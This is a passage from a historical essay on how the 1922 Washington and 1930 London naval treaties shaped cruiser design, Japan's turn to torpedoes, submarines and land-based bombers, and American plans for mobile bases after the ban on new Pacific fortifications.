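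Britain could not have fitted its plans into that total. After its thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers, the other 57 ships would have had to share what remained:

(400,000 − 130,000) / 57 ≈ 4,700 tons each

Small British cruisers might have met American cruisers more than twice their size. Britain could accept a low cruiser total only if the United States agreed to small guns, and the United States would accept small ships in the British fleet but not in its own.

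The delegates came closer to agreement than the public quarrel suggested. In mid-July the British and Japanese worked out a compromise of 500,000 tons for British cruisers and destroyers together, plus an allowance of over-age ships. It allowed Britain twelve 8-inch cruisers and Japan eight. The British delegates liked it, but Beatty told ministers that the tonnage for small cruisers and destroyers was too low, and the Cabinet called the delegates home.

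They returned demanding that all other new cruisers stay below 6,000 tons and carry no gun larger than 6 inches. Gibson would not accept smaller guns on new ships, though he saw "no insuperable difficulties" outside the cruiser question. Allen Dulles, the American legal adviser, suggested a clause that would let any party reopen the talks if another's building alarmed it. Lord Cecil wanted the clause to cover also any plan for new cruisers with guns above 6 inches. The Cabinet rejected the clause on 3 August, the conference ended the next day, and Cecil resigned from the government.

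Hall is sceptical of the British case. Submarines had nearly starved Britain in the war, and destroyers, not cruisers, had defeated them. Britain had also begun more 10,000-ton ships than anyone else while telling others that smaller ones would do. American officers could reasonably suspect that it wanted to stop the competition in large cruisers while it was ahead. Neither navy had asked the other before the conference what it could accept, so each arrived with a fixed programme and first heard the other's in public.

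### The exchange rate in Article 18

The London treaty's split between heavy and light cruisers gave both countries part of what they had wanted at Geneva. Article 18 also let the United States exchange each of its last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones, a curious figure that makes sense once we compare the totals. Britain's two cruiser allowances came to 339,000 tons and the American ones to 323,500. If the United States stopped at fifteen heavy cruisers, or 150,000 tons, and kept its basic 143,500 tons of light ones, it would need another 45,500 tons to match Britain:

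(339,000 − 150,000 − 143,500) / 3 ≈ 15,167

One and a half tons of light cruisers for each ton of heavy cruisers was thus the rate that made the totals equal. It does not necessarily reflect anyone's estimate of how the ships would perform in battle.

American officers disagreed about whether the bargain was good. In the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), a summary of testimony to its naval committee, nine admirals denied that the treaty gave parity with Britain, while three admirals and the Secretary of the Navy said that it did. Rear Admiral Day thought that the United States could match British tonnage only with ships it did not need. Admiral Pratt replied that the option gave full equality in tons and that the navy need "never reduce the size of a single ship below 10,000 tons". Pratt had noticed the provision that mattered most for design, which limited light cruisers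 to smaller guns but kept the old limit on their size.

The United States did not use the option. The lists in the U.S. Naval Institute's survey show that it built all eighteen heavy cruisers.

The new totals also left plenty of room to build. Hansard (1930) gives the tonnage of completed cruisers under twenty years old in April 1930, which can be compared with the limits for the end of 1936.

| | April 1930 (tons) | Allowed at end of 1936 (tons) |
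|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 327,111 | 339,000 |
| United States | 90,500 | 323,500 |
| Japan | 166,815 | 208,850 |

Joseph Kenworthy, a member of Parliament, complained that all three fleets would grow under a treaty for the reduction of armaments. A. V. Alexander, the minister responsible for the navy, called the comparison most unfair because it left out ships under construction and those the powers would have built without a treaty. He had a point, but the treaty still allowed the United States more than three times its existing fleet.

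### Fifteen 6-inch guns

Japan and Britain had already started as many 8-inch cruisers as the London treaty allowed them, so they could add only light cruisers. The United States could begin only a few more heavy ones. Britain began building the kind of cruiser it had wanted at Geneva, first the 7,000-ton *Leander* and then the 5,200-ton *Arethusa*, which carried only six guns.

Japan instead announced the *Mogami* class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns on a declared 8,500 tons. The US Navy matched that armament in the *Brooklyn* class, beginning in 1935. These ships carried fifteen 6-inch guns in five turrets and a 5-inch belt like that of *New Orleans*, on close to 10,000 tons. The United States built seven, as many as its remaining light-cruiser allowance permitted, and added two closely related ships to replace older ones. Six of these nine ships were among the fifteen cruisers that Congress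 had authorised in 1929, when the navy still expected to arm them all with 8-inch guns.

A *Brooklyn* was a light cruiser only by the treaty's definition. The 1931 article had already argued that a 6-inch gun could fire two to three times as fast as an 8-inch one. If we take 2.5 times, and count a 6-inch armour-piercing shell as half the weight of an 8-inch one, we can compare fifteen of the smaller guns with the nine on *New Orleans*:

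(15 × 2.5 × 0.5) / 9 ≈ 2.1

The light cruiser *Brooklyn* could fire about twice the weight of shell per minute as the heavy cruiser. The heavy cruiser kept the advantage at long range, where 6-inch shells could not penetrate her armour, but at shorter range or at night the *Brooklyn* might well win. The negotiators had used gun calibre to separate strong cruisers from weak ones, but within five years designers had largely removed the difference in strength.

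Britain wanted numbers more than any other navy did, but it again had to build larger cruisers because others had done so. Its next large class, *Southampton*, had twelve 6-inch guns on 9,100 tons. The London treaty, in the NavWeaps text, allowed Britain to complete 91,000 tons of replacement cruisers by the end of 1936, enough for thirteen *Leanders* but only ten *Southamptons*.

The powers did not lower the limit until 1936. Papers Past's *Smaller Cruisers* reported from London that February that they had agreed on 8,000 tons and 6-inch guns, which might save £300,000 on each new British ship. The next British class, *Fiji*, was designed to 8,000 tons and still mounted twelve guns. The standard British design shrank when the maximum did, which is some of the best evidence that the limits themselves shaped the ships.

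### New ships for old jobs

The treaties redirected cruiser design. Before 1922 hardly anyone was building cruisers as large and heavily armed as the Washington Treaty allowed. Afterwards all five signatory navies did, and after 1930 the three bound by the London Treaty's gun limits moved to large ships with smaller guns. Some engineering progress followed, mainly in saving weight.

It is much harder to show that the treaty cruisers introduced a new way of fighting. Britain used its own for trade protection, the job it had built the *Hawkins* class to do. In 1931 six were on that duty overseas and about as many were with the fleet in the Atlantic. The US Navy wanted its cruisers to scout ahead of the battle line, but the 1931 critic remarked that lookouts on a heavy cruiser could see no further than those on a light one. He thought the remaining uses for heavy cruisers were to strengthen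 a scouting line, hunt carriers in bad flying weather and chase smaller cruisers. Pratt planned to have them escort fast carriers, which was a newer task, but it arose from the development of carriers and would have suited any cruiser that could keep up.

The new type also made other ships more expensive. The same writer expected carriers to need heavier guns, better protection or more speed to survive an encounter with a treaty cruiser, and destroyers to grow to around 1,800 tons. Some of this effort was therefore a response to a ship that existed in such numbers only because the treaty had set its limit at 10,000 tons. Most cruiser building in these years expanded a familiar type with better engineering, so it did not meet the test of a new method that works.

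Japan is the likely exception. Its officers intended their heavy cruisers to help wear down a larger American battle fleet, partly through night torpedo attacks, and trained hard for this. On 9 August 1942 Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal, and fatally damaged four heavy cruisers in well under an hour. Three of them, *Astoria*, *Quincy* and *Vincennes*, belonged to the better-armoured *New Orleans* class. The treaties set the same nominal limits on the size and guns of Japanese and Allied cruisers, but did not restrict torpedoes or night training.

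## Japan's turn to weapons outside the limits

The Japanese cruisers at Savo Island carried torpedoes that their navy had developed mainly to sink American battleships. The 1922 treaty allowed Japan three battleships for every five American ones, so the Japanese naval staff tried to use weapons that the treaty did not limit for part of the battleship's job, destroying other battleships. This is substitution into unlimited classes, a narrower idea than redirection. A navy that builds submarines for raiding trade with the money it saved on battleships has redirected effort, but it has substituted submarines for battleships only if the submarines do work that the banned battleships would have done.

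Of the three main naval powers, Japan had the strongest reason to develop weapons outside the treaty limits. The United States had more battleships than Japan, so anything that made battleships easier to sink would reduce the value of that lead. Each American battleship lost to a torpedo would also bring the two fleets closer to equality.

### Why 70 per cent and not 60

The Japanese demand for 70 per cent of American strength went back to 1907, according to Asada's *From Washington to London* (1993). Planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be at least half as strong again as the defending fleet. Cho traces this assumption to two naval strategists, Satō Tetsutarō and Akiyama Saneyuki. By their rule Japan needed 1/1.5 of American strength, or about 67 per cent, which the navy rounded up. The American advantage under the two ratios would be:

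- at 70 per cent: 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43
- at 60 per cent: 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

Japanese officers believed that the US Navy needed a superiority of three to two, or 1.5 to 1, for an offensive across the Pacific. If Japan had 70 percent of American strength, the American advantage would be about 1.43 to 1, but at 60 percent it would be about 1.67 to 1. They therefore thought that ten percentage points could decide a war. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a secret plan by three American officers for such an offensive. From reports like this, the Japanese staff concluded that the US Navy also thought it needed a superiority of three to two.

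The rule was only rough. A model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 gives a different picture. It makes a fleet's strength proportional to the square of its numbers, because a larger fleet fires more shells and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets. If fifteen American battleships fought nine equally good Japanese ones to the finish, the number of American survivors would be

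√(15² − 9²) = 12

With 70 per cent, Japan would have had the equivalent of 10.5 ships and still lost, with nearly eleven American ships surviving. Sinking American ships before the battle would have made much more difference. If Japan had sunk three first, about eight American ships would have survived the battle, and if it had sunk six, the two fleets would have destroyed each other.

### Wearing down a fleet on its way west

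The Japanese called their plan interception and attrition. Cho, who draws heavily on Evans and Peattie's history of the Japanese navy, *Kaigun* (1997), finds a vague version of it in the defence policy of 1918. Asada dates the attrition stage to the revised policy of 1923, a year after the Washington treaty. Admiral Ozawa Jisaburō, who commanded carriers in the Second World War, gave a later date in his postwar essay *Development of the Japanese Navy's Operational Concept against America*. He wrote that the idea of submarines pursuing the American fleet from Hawaii appeared only around 1934. Ozawa relied largely on memory, but the dates are compatible if the staff adopted the idea in 1923 and had submarines good enough to carry it out a decade later.

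By the late 1930s the plan had roughly these stages:

1. Japan invades the Philippines, which provokes the American fleet into coming to the rescue.
2. Submarines watch Pearl Harbor, report when the fleet sails, then follow and attack it.
3. Bombers from island airfields attack it as it moves west.
4. Cruisers and destroyers attack at night with torpedoes.
5. The Japanese battleships meet what is left at dawn.

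According to NavWeaps, the night attack would begin with eleven groups of ships launching 130 torpedoes from about 20,000 metres. The staff expected twenty of them to hit ten American capital ships. Fast battleships and heavy cruisers would then break through the American screen so that destroyers could fire the rest of their torpedoes from as close as 2,000 metres. The battle at dawn would open with another 280 torpedoes.

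All this assumed that the Americans would come quickly. According to Asada, some Japanese officers asked what would happen if the Americans waited until they had built up overwhelming strength, and the staff had no good answer. If the Americans waited, the ratio would hardly matter, because the United States could outbuild Japan once war began.

### Submarines and destroyers

Rear Admiral Suetsugu Nobumasa worked out the submarines' role while commanding a submarine squadron from 1923 to 1925. The role required big, fast boats. *I-1*, completed in 1926, displaced about 2,000 tons and could cruise about 24,000 nautical miles at 10 knots, enough to reach Hawaii, wait there for weeks and return. *I-68*, completed in 1934, could make 23 knots on the surface, faster than any American battleship.

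Even so, pursuing a fleet was hard. A submarine that dived to attack could make only about 8 knots. If it then surfaced 50 miles behind a fleet moving at 14 knots, it would need about five and a half hours to catch up at its full surface speed of 23 knots. Aircraft could find it during that time. Ozawa says the navy was never confident that its submarines could follow and attack a fleet with strong air cover.

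The Japanese navy also wanted its destroyers to sink battleships. It laid down the first of the *Fubuki* class in 1926 and commissioned her in 1928. American destroyers of the time were left over from the First World War.

| | American wartime destroyer | *Fubuki* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | about 1,200 tons | about 1,750 tons |
| Guns | 4 of 4-inch | 6 of 5-inch, in enclosed mounts |
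| Torpedo tubes | 12 of 21-inch | 9 of 24-inch, with reloads |
| Speed | 35 knots | 38 knots |

Japan had built 24 *Fubuki* destroyers by 1933. The London treaty allowed a navy to use only 16 per cent of its destroyer tonnage for ships above 1,500 tons. For Japan that was 16,880 tons, or nine *Fubukis*. Japan could keep those it had already begun, but new destroyers had to be smaller.

The Washington treaty seems to have influenced what Japan required of its small ships more than how many it built. Cho's figures show that Japan completed about twelve destroyers and nine submarines a year from 1920 to 1922, but only about five of each a year from 1923 to 1930. The later destroyers were larger, but probably not by enough to make up for the lower numbers. Cho also reports that Japan built 262,200 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines from 1922 to 1927, which was 40 per cent of the total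 for the five treaty powers and ten times the American figure. Japan's share was high largely because other navies, which had plenty of wartime ships, had cut back even more.

### The oxygen torpedo

An ordinary torpedo of the 1920s burned fuel in compressed air, which is only about a fifth oxygen. The rest, almost all nitrogen, takes up space in the flask without helping the fuel burn, and leaves a trail of bubbles on the surface. A flask of pure oxygen holds nearly five times as much oxygen, and the exhaust is mainly steam and carbon dioxide, which dissolve in seawater and leave little wake. However, pure oxygen can explode on contact with a trace of grease.

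Japan first experimented with oxygen torpedoes in 1924 and gave up after repeated failures, according to The Tides of History (2019). WW2DB says a naval officer returned from Britain in 1926 with news that the Royal Navy had an oxygen torpedo for its two new *Nelson*-class battleships. The British weapon used oxygen-enriched air, but his report helped persuade Japan to try again. A team under Rear Admiral Kishimoto Kaneji began work in 1928 and solved the main problem by starting the engine on ordinary air and gradually switching to oxygen.

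The navy adopted the torpedo in 1933 as the Type 93, which American writers later called the "Long Lance". It was 24 inches in diameter, weighed almost 6,000 pounds and carried a warhead of nearly 1,100 pounds. It could run 21,900 yards at 48 to 50 knots, or twice as far at 36 to 38 knots. The standard American destroyer torpedo of 1941 could run about 6,000 yards at 45 knots.

Long range made torpedoes harder to aim. At 49 knots a torpedo takes 13 minutes to cover 20,000 metres, and a fleet steaming at 15 knots moves more than three nautical miles in that time. The officer aiming has to guess that the enemy will hold its course. Darkness helped, because the target might not know that anyone had fired.

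Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the Washington ratio, took command of the main fleet in December 1926 and ordered relentless night drills. One night in August 1927, two cruisers rammed two destroyers, and about 120 men died or were injured. Asada quotes Katō as telling his commanders afterwards, "We must devote ourselves more and more to this kind of drill." Katō said the navy had put all its energy into such training ever since it accepted the 10:10:6 ratio.

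### After London: aircraft and very small ships

The London treaty of 1930 capped most of the classes that Japan had been using as substitutes, and Katō called the whole offer "the crust of a pie without filling". Japan had wanted 78,000 tons of submarines and received 52,700. Its civilian delegates thought they had done well to get parity with the United States, but the naval staff saw a cut of a third. Submarines do not fight other submarines, so the staff cared about how many it could post across the Pacific, not how many the Americans had.

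Cho lists four ways the staff tried to make up for what it had lost: improving the ships it was allowed, putting heavy weapons on the ships under 600 tons that the treaty exempted, developing aircraft, and building auxiliary ships that it could later convert. Two building programmes followed. The First Replenishment Programme, which the Japanese parliament approved in 1931, paid for 39 ships, including the four *Mogami* cruisers, and 14 naval air groups. The second, in 1934, added 48 ships and eight air groups, with 432 million yen for ships and 33 million for aviation.

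The change was much larger in the navy's budget as a whole. The total fell by 23.8 per cent in 1931, but aviation spending rose by 9.1 per cent. Aviation's share grew from 8.7 per cent in 1923 to 14.3 per cent in 1930 and 34.3 per cent in 1937. This is some of the best financial evidence for redirection in the treaty period, though aircraft were improving fast and would have attracted more money anyway.

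Some of the money went into long-range bombers that flew from land and so used no carrier tonnage. In 1930 the navy asked for a range of 3,800 kilometres, which no Japanese company could achieve. In its 1932 requirements the navy emphasised a land-based torpedo bomber, and the twin-engined Mitsubishi G3M first flew in 1935. In 1937 G3Ms crossed the East China Sea to bomb Chinese cities. A faster successor, the G4M, entered service in 1941. The navy did without crew armour and fuel-tank protection to get the range and speed it wanted.

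Japan's defence policy shows how its planners' thinking changed. The 1923 version called for 40 cruisers and mentioned no land-based air units, while the 1936 version called for 28 cruisers and 65 such units.

### Tomozuru and the Fourth Fleet

The navy designed the *Chidori* class, which it called torpedo boats, to use the 600-ton exemption. Each ship was planned to displace 535 tons and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, half as many guns as a *Fubuki* on less than a third of the weight. Guns and tubes sit high in a ship, and a small hull has little weight low down to balance them.

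*Tomozuru*, the third of the class, entered service in late February 1934. On 12 March she capsized in rough weather off Sasebo during a night exercise, and 100 of the 113 men aboard died. The navy fitted her sister ships with smaller guns, removed half their torpedo tubes and added ballast. It also checked the stability of its other new ships and had to rebuild several. The *Hatsuharu*-class destroyers, designed to fit the London limits, lost a third of their torpedo tubes. The next class of torpedo boats displaced about 840 tons, well above the limit for the exemption they were supposed to use.

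On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, a force assembled for the annual manoeuvres, sailed into a typhoon east of Honshū. The waves tore the bows off two *Fubuki*-class destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yūgiri*, damaged many other ships and cracked the welded hull of the new cruiser *Mogami*. Fifty-four men died. This time the hulls were too weak, because designers had made them too light.

The navy spent the next few years reinforcing its ships. The *Fubukis* grew to about 2,050 tons, more than the London treaty allowed for any destroyer, and lost three or four knots.

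The treaties are only partly to blame for this. The 1930 rules dictated the size of *Tomozuru* and *Hatsuharu*, but Japan designed the *Fubuki* when a destroyer could still displace up to 10,000 tons, so the navy could have given it a heavier hull. The naval staff wanted more weapons per ton than the shipyards could safely deliver, and the London limits made this habit more dangerous.

### The substitutes at war

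The great battle never took place. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the fleet in 1941, chose to attack Pearl Harbor with carriers instead, and no American battle fleet sailed west to relieve the Philippines. The war therefore tested each substitute separately.

The land-based bombers succeeded first. On 10 December 1941 about 85 of them flew from bases near Saigon to attack two British capital ships off Malaya, the old battlecruiser *Repulse* and the new battleship *Prince of Wales*, which was built to the limits of the 1936 treaty. The bombers sank both ships, killing 840 men, and lost three aircraft. These were the first capital ships that aircraft alone had sunk while the ships were under way at sea and able to fight back. According to NavWeaps, the G3Ms used an aerial torpedo designed in 1931 with a charge of only 331 pounds.

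The British ships had no fighters to protect them, but the carrier *Lexington* did when seventeen G4Ms attacked her without a fighter escort near the Solomon Islands on 20 February 1942. Her fighters and the American ships' guns destroyed nearly all of the bombers, and none hit her. The bombers' unprotected fuel tanks gave them their range but also made them burn easily.

The night torpedo attacks off Guadalcanal also worked, though less well than the plan required, so they meet the test of innovation as a new way of fighting that works. Japanese ships fired about 213 torpedoes, by NavWeaps's estimate, in six surface battles around Guadalcanal between August and November 1942, and 23 of them (11 per cent) hit. At Tassafaronga on 30 November, an American force of five cruisers and six destroyers surprised eight Japanese destroyers on a supply run. The Japanese sank one cruiser, badly damaged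 three others and lost one destroyer.

The pre-war plan needed about 15 per cent of the torpedoes to hit, mostly at long range. In 21 battles from 1942 to 1944, about 6 per cent hit, and in the long-range Battle of the Java Sea only three of some 164 did. At 6 per cent, the opening salvo of 130 would have scored eight hits instead of twenty. This comparison is a little harsh, because a line of battleships would have been easier to hit than manoeuvring cruisers and destroyers. Still, NavWeaps suggests that the Type 93's speed was worth more than its range, and that the navy should have planned to fire at close range.

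The torpedoes were also dangerous to carry. In June 1942, after Midway, American aircraft bombed the cruisers *Mogami* and *Mikuma*. *Mogami*'s crew had thrown her torpedoes overboard, and she survived, but *Mikuma*'s torpedoes exploded and destroyed her.

The submarines fell furthest short of what the staff had expected. Japan began the war with 65, according to the Hoover Institution, and posted more than twenty around Hawaii for the attack on Pearl Harbor, but they sank no warships there. At Midway the submarines reached their patrol line after the American carriers had passed it. In 1942 they sank *Wasp* and the damaged *Yorktown* and twice put *Saratoga* out of action, but they never wore down a fleet on the move or sank an American battleship. Because the navy trained them to hunt warships, they also sank little merchant shipping, roughly 900,000 tons over the whole war compared with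 about five million for American submarines.

### Was any of this new?

Japan favored torpedoes and night attacks long before the treaties. Its torpedo boats attacked the Chinese fleet at night in 1895, and its destroyers began the 1904 war with Russia with a night attack on Port Arthur. Ozawa writes that the navy added cruisers to its night force around 1922 because of what it had learned from Jutland, and does not mention the treaty. Hirama (1991) argues in *Japanese Naval Preparations for World War II* that limits on armament had shaped the navy's outlook "from its beginning".

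| Substitute | First step | Treaties already signed |
|---|---|---|
| Night torpedo attack | 1895 | None |
| 24-inch torpedo | about 1920 | None |
| Large, long-range submarines | 1921 | None |
| Oxygen torpedo | 1924 | Washington |
| *Fubuki* class | 1926 | Washington |
| Torpedo boats under 600 tons | 1931 | Washington and London |
| Land-based torpedo bombers | 1932 | Washington and London |

The first three began too early to have originated in the treaties. Whether the next two did depends on the navy's motive. Asada argues that major innovations in Japanese technology and planning came from the navy's effort to overcome the 60 per cent ratio, and Katō's speech after the collisions supports him. But Katō hated the treaty and had good reason to present everything the navy did as an answer to it. Japan would also have been weaker than the United States without a treaty. Cho puts the American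 economy of 1921 at 9.7 times the size of Japan's, and a navy that expected the Americans to outbuild it would have wanted better torpedoes anyway.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for redirection. Nobody would have chosen 535 tons for a ship with three 5-inch guns if the treaty had not exempted ships of up to 600 tons. The navy had been interested in aircraft since 1909 and would probably have acquired the bombers eventually, but it began to demand long-range aircraft for the attrition plan in the same year that the London treaty cut the submarines and cruisers meant to carry out that plan.

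## The ban on new Pacific bases and the fleet that could do without them

Japan's plan to wear down the American fleet relied on that fleet fighting thousands of miles from its nearest large dockyard. Article XIX of the 1922 treaty made this more certain. In it, the United States, Britain and Japan promised to leave their fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific as they were on the day of signing. The article did not limit ships, but John Kuehn, the historian whose *Agents of Innovation* Pearlman reviewed, argued in a 2009 interview for the U.S. Naval Institute's blog that it influenced the design of the American fleet more than any other part of the treaty.

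### Which islands the clause covered

The ban prevented the three powers from building new bases or fortifications, strengthening coast defences, or expanding their facilities for repairing and maintaining ships in the areas it covered. They could only replace worn-out weapons and equipment there. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States defines the areas separately for each power.

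| Power | Frozen | Free to build |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians | Hawaii; islands close to the US mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone |
| British Empire | Hong Kong; its Pacific islands east of 110° east, such as Fiji | Singapore, Australia and its territories, New Zealand, islands close to Canada |
| Japan | The Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Ōshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores | The home islands |

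Singapore, where Britain had decided in 1921 to build a large base, was exempt because it lies at about 104° east, west of the British line. The list did not include the islands that Japan had taken from Germany in the war, but Japan held them under a League of Nations mandate that already forbade bases.

The United States lost the most from the three promises, although they look alike. Japan's main dockyards were in its home islands, near the likely fighting. The United States gave up the right to build dockyards in Guam and the Philippines, the only places it held within easy reach of Japan.

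### What Katō wanted with the clause

According to *The General Staff That Wasn't*, a US Army War College podcast (Kuehn and Clark, 2019), Admiral Katō's reasoning was about dry docks. Without a dry dock, which lets workers reach the underside of a ship, a navy cannot properly repair a torpedo hole or scrape off the weed that slows the ship down. The US Navy's main dock in the Philippines, the floating dock *Dewey*, could lift 16,000 tons, but the battleship *Maryland* displaced 32,600. Article XIX barred the navy from installing a larger dock.

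A simple calculation shows how much this could matter to Japan. The Washington ceilings implied fifteen American battleships to nine Japanese, more than the 1.5 to 1 that Japanese planners feared. Suppose that two American ships were out of action because nobody could repair them nearby:

13 / 9 ≈ 1.44

That is close to the 1.43 to 1 that Japan would have faced under the 70 per cent ratio it wanted. Repairs would also take a long time. A damaged ship making 10 knots would need about 20 days to get from Manila to Hawaii, but only six to reach a dock on Guam.

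Braisted writes that the General Board had opposed any limit on bases the battle fleet would need on its way west, but that the diplomats accepted the clause to win Japan's agreement to the ratio. In 1927 the Board worried that Japan would ask to extend the ban to Hawaii and perhaps Panama. It hoped that Britain, which had Singapore to protect, would help prevent this.

Some American politicians also saw the ratio and the bases as a single bargain. Andrade records that when the London treaty gave Japan a ratio of about 70 per cent in smaller warships, Senator George Moses proposed a statement that the new ratio cancelled the American promise not to fortify the islands. The Senate did not adopt the statement.

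### Bringing the bases along

War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan, had assumed that the United States would fortify Guam and Subic Bay in the Philippines and build dry docks there. The fleet would cross the Pacific, refit at these bases and fight. Kuehn argues that Article XIX forced the navy to plan instead for a fleet that could cross without these bases, seize islands on the way and bring its own bases. During the same years, the Marine Corps was working out how to seize the islands.

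Such a fleet needed long-range ships, repair ships and docks that could follow it, and a way to refuel far from port. It also needed carriers, because it would have no friendly airfields. None of this conflicted with the treaty. The limits on warships did not apply to supply ships, and a floating dock kept in California or Hawaii did not add to the facilities on the islands where the treaty banned new bases.

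After the conference the General Board wrote "U.S. Naval Policy 1922", a statement based on the new limits, and the navy distributed it throughout the fleet. The Board meant it to last ten years, with annual reviews. Kuehn says that floating docks then became a leading item in the building priorities the Board sent to the Secretary of the Navy each year. According to Dingman's account for the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Edward Eberle, the Chief of Naval Operations, proposed in 1925 to make up for the lost bases with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation and 10,000-ton cruisers. President Coolidge told him to set priorities and cut the budget.

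This is good evidence that senior officers linked the clause to the ships they wanted, but weaker evidence that the clause made them want those ships. An admiral who already wanted cruisers and submarines could now cite the lack of bases as a reason to buy them.

### How much range was new?

The Board's cruiser requirements fit Kuehn's argument. Before the 1927 Geneva conference, the Board refused to divide cruisers into classes, partly because the United States might then have to build smaller ships with too short a range. But the navy already had few overseas bases before 1922, and would have wanted long-range cruisers even with a dockyard on Guam.

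Submarines allow a closer check. The *Gato* class, which entered service from the end of 1941, could travel about 11,000 nautical miles on the surface at 10 knots. Hawaii is about 3,400 nautical miles from Tokyo Bay, so after allowing for the return trip a *Gato* had fuel for

11,000 − (2 × 3,400) = 4,200 nautical miles

of patrolling, or more than two weeks of continuous cruising. Kuehn credits the General Board with helping to develop these boats, and they did great damage to Japanese shipping. However, the navy had begun building *V-1*, a submarine meant to accompany the battle fleet, about three weeks before Hughes's speech. Her designers gave her a range of some 6,000 nautical miles, or 10,000 with extra fuel in her ballast tanks. The later boats were far more reliable and could stay out longer, but the navy was already seeking submarines that could cross the Pacific.

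### An idea from 1904

The idea of a mobile base was also older than the treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Movable Base* (1904) described one with floating docks, repair ships, coal ships, ammunition ships, and ships to bring new crewmen and take away the wounded. Most of these would be fast enough to keep up with the fleet. The dock would come in sections, so that tugs could tow them by different routes and the loss of one would not be serious.

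The navy soon learned how hard floating dry docks were to move. Towing *Dewey* some 13,000 miles from Maryland to the Philippines took 150 days, according to Morra (2011), in *The Evolutionary Development of Floating Dry Docks*. Towing lines broke and the towing engines failed.

In March 1920 Commander D. C. Webb, a student at the Naval War College, suggested a floating dry dock with its own engines to support "overseas naval campaigns". The navy's designers drew one 1,050 feet long with a speed of 10 knots, as shown in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Preliminary Design Plan for a "Self-Propelled Floating Dry Dock"* (2007), but the navy did not pursue it.

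Article XIX did not give the navy the idea of mobile docks, though it may have made the idea more important. In 1920 a mobile dock was an alternative to the permanent docks the navy hoped to build on Guam, and in 1922 the treaty ruled those out. But if the clause had made mobile docks urgent, we would expect the navy to have acquired some fairly soon, and it did not.

### Twelve years to the first dock

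A floating dock has hollow walls and a hollow bottom. The crew floods them until the dock sinks low enough for a ship to enter, then pumps the water out to raise the dock with the ship inside. To follow a fleet, a dock must also survive storms under tow and have its own power, workshops and living quarters.

The navy's engineers studied such docks through the 1920s, but Congress did not fund one until 1933. The first, *ARD-1*, was shaped like a ship and could lift 2,200 tons, far too little for a cruiser or battleship. Naval Historical Center's *Building the Navy's Bases in World War II* calls it the first dock in any navy that was self-sufficient enough to accompany a fleet into distant waters. A trade notice in Maritime History of the Great Lakes' *Latest Data on New Marine Work* said that it would serve destroyers, submarines and minesweepers, especially when the fleet operated abroad.

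In 1935 the navy obtained $10 million for *ARD-3*, a floating dock 1,027 feet long that could lift any ship in the fleet. Wages and prices then rose, and the lowest bids came to $16 million. Henry Roosevelt, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, had told a congressional committee that an ordinary dry dock of similar size would cost only about $8 million. The committee doubted that a floating dock was worth the extra money if it would normally do the same job at Pearl Harbor. Admiral Joseph Taussig replied that building an ordinary dock instead would be "a decided step backward" for the fleet's operations. Congress refused to increase the funding, and the navy abandoned the project.

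| Dock | Could lift (tons) | Money granted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ARD-1* | 2,200 | 1933 | Completed 1934 |
| *ARD-3* | 50,000 | 1935, but too little | Never built |
| *ARD-2* and *ARD-5* | 3,500 each | 1940 | Completed spring 1942 |
| Large sectional docks | 55,000 or 90,000 | 1942 | In service from 1943 |

The United States entered the war with three naval floating docks, *ARD-1* and two from the early 1900s. Morra writes that the total rose to 153 during the war.

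Kuehn accepts that the navy had not built its mobile bases by 1941, but he credits the planners with a "blueprint" and says on the podcast that they had worked out the designs before the war. He is right about the small docks, since the navy built *ARD-2* and *ARD-5* from plans that were several years old, with slight changes.

The docks for battleships and carriers fit his account less well. The engineers had studied docks built in sections, which are easier to tow than a single large hull, but the navy's ship designers demanded more strength than any practical joint between the sections could provide. According to the Naval Historical Center, the engineers never settled on a design before the war. They could go ahead only in 1942, when the navy accepted a much weaker dock. Each of the larger docks had ten sections, which crews towed to a harbour with their side walls folded down. The crews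 then raised the walls with hydraulic jacks and welded the sections together. The pre-war studies probably saved time, but the navy still had to solve the main problem after the fighting had begun.

### Fuel at sea

Refuelling at sea has a similar history. In 1904 navies could pass coal between moving ships on a line strung between their masts, but the transfer was so slow in bad weather that a ship could burn more coal than it received. Oil was much easier to transfer because sailors could pump it through a hose. In 1917 the American oiler *Maumee* refuelled moving destroyers in the mid-Atlantic, so the navy had a working method for small ships five years before the treaty.

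Large ships usually refuelled in harbour until the end of the 1930s. In 1939, after Article XIX had lapsed, the US Navy tested refuelling at sea with the carrier *Saratoga* and received *Cimarron*, the first of a class of 18-knot oilers. Any navy that wanted to attack across the Pacific had to be able to refuel at sea. Japan's carriers did so on their way to Pearl Harbor, although Article XIX had not restricted their home dockyards.

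The American system proved itself in 1944 as an innovation, in the sense of a new way of fighting that works. That October the Pacific Fleet began using the lagoon of Ulithi, about 1,500 nautical miles from Tokyo, as a base made up largely of ships. Repair ships and small floating docks mended damaged warships there, while oilers took fuel to the carriers at sea. The plan was much as Kuehn describes it, but Congress did not pay for most of the equipment until after 1940.

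### Would Congress have fortified Guam?

Kuehn's argument holds only if the clause stopped the United States from building bases. But Andrade says it is "certain" that Congress would not have given the navy the bases it wanted even without the ban. The United States had owned Guam and the Philippines since 1898 but had built no dock there for a modern battleship.

Events after the treaty lapsed support him. In December 1938 a board of naval officers recommended a major base on Guam. The navy asked for only $5 million to begin improving the harbour, and in February 1939 the House of Representatives refused by 205 votes to 168. The vote is an imperfect guide to what Congress would have done in the 1920s, because many members in 1939 were afraid of provoking Japan, which seemed much more dangerous by then. But Congress in the 1920s was also unwilling to pay for cruisers that the treaty allowed,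 and it seems unlikely to have been more willing to pay for bases.

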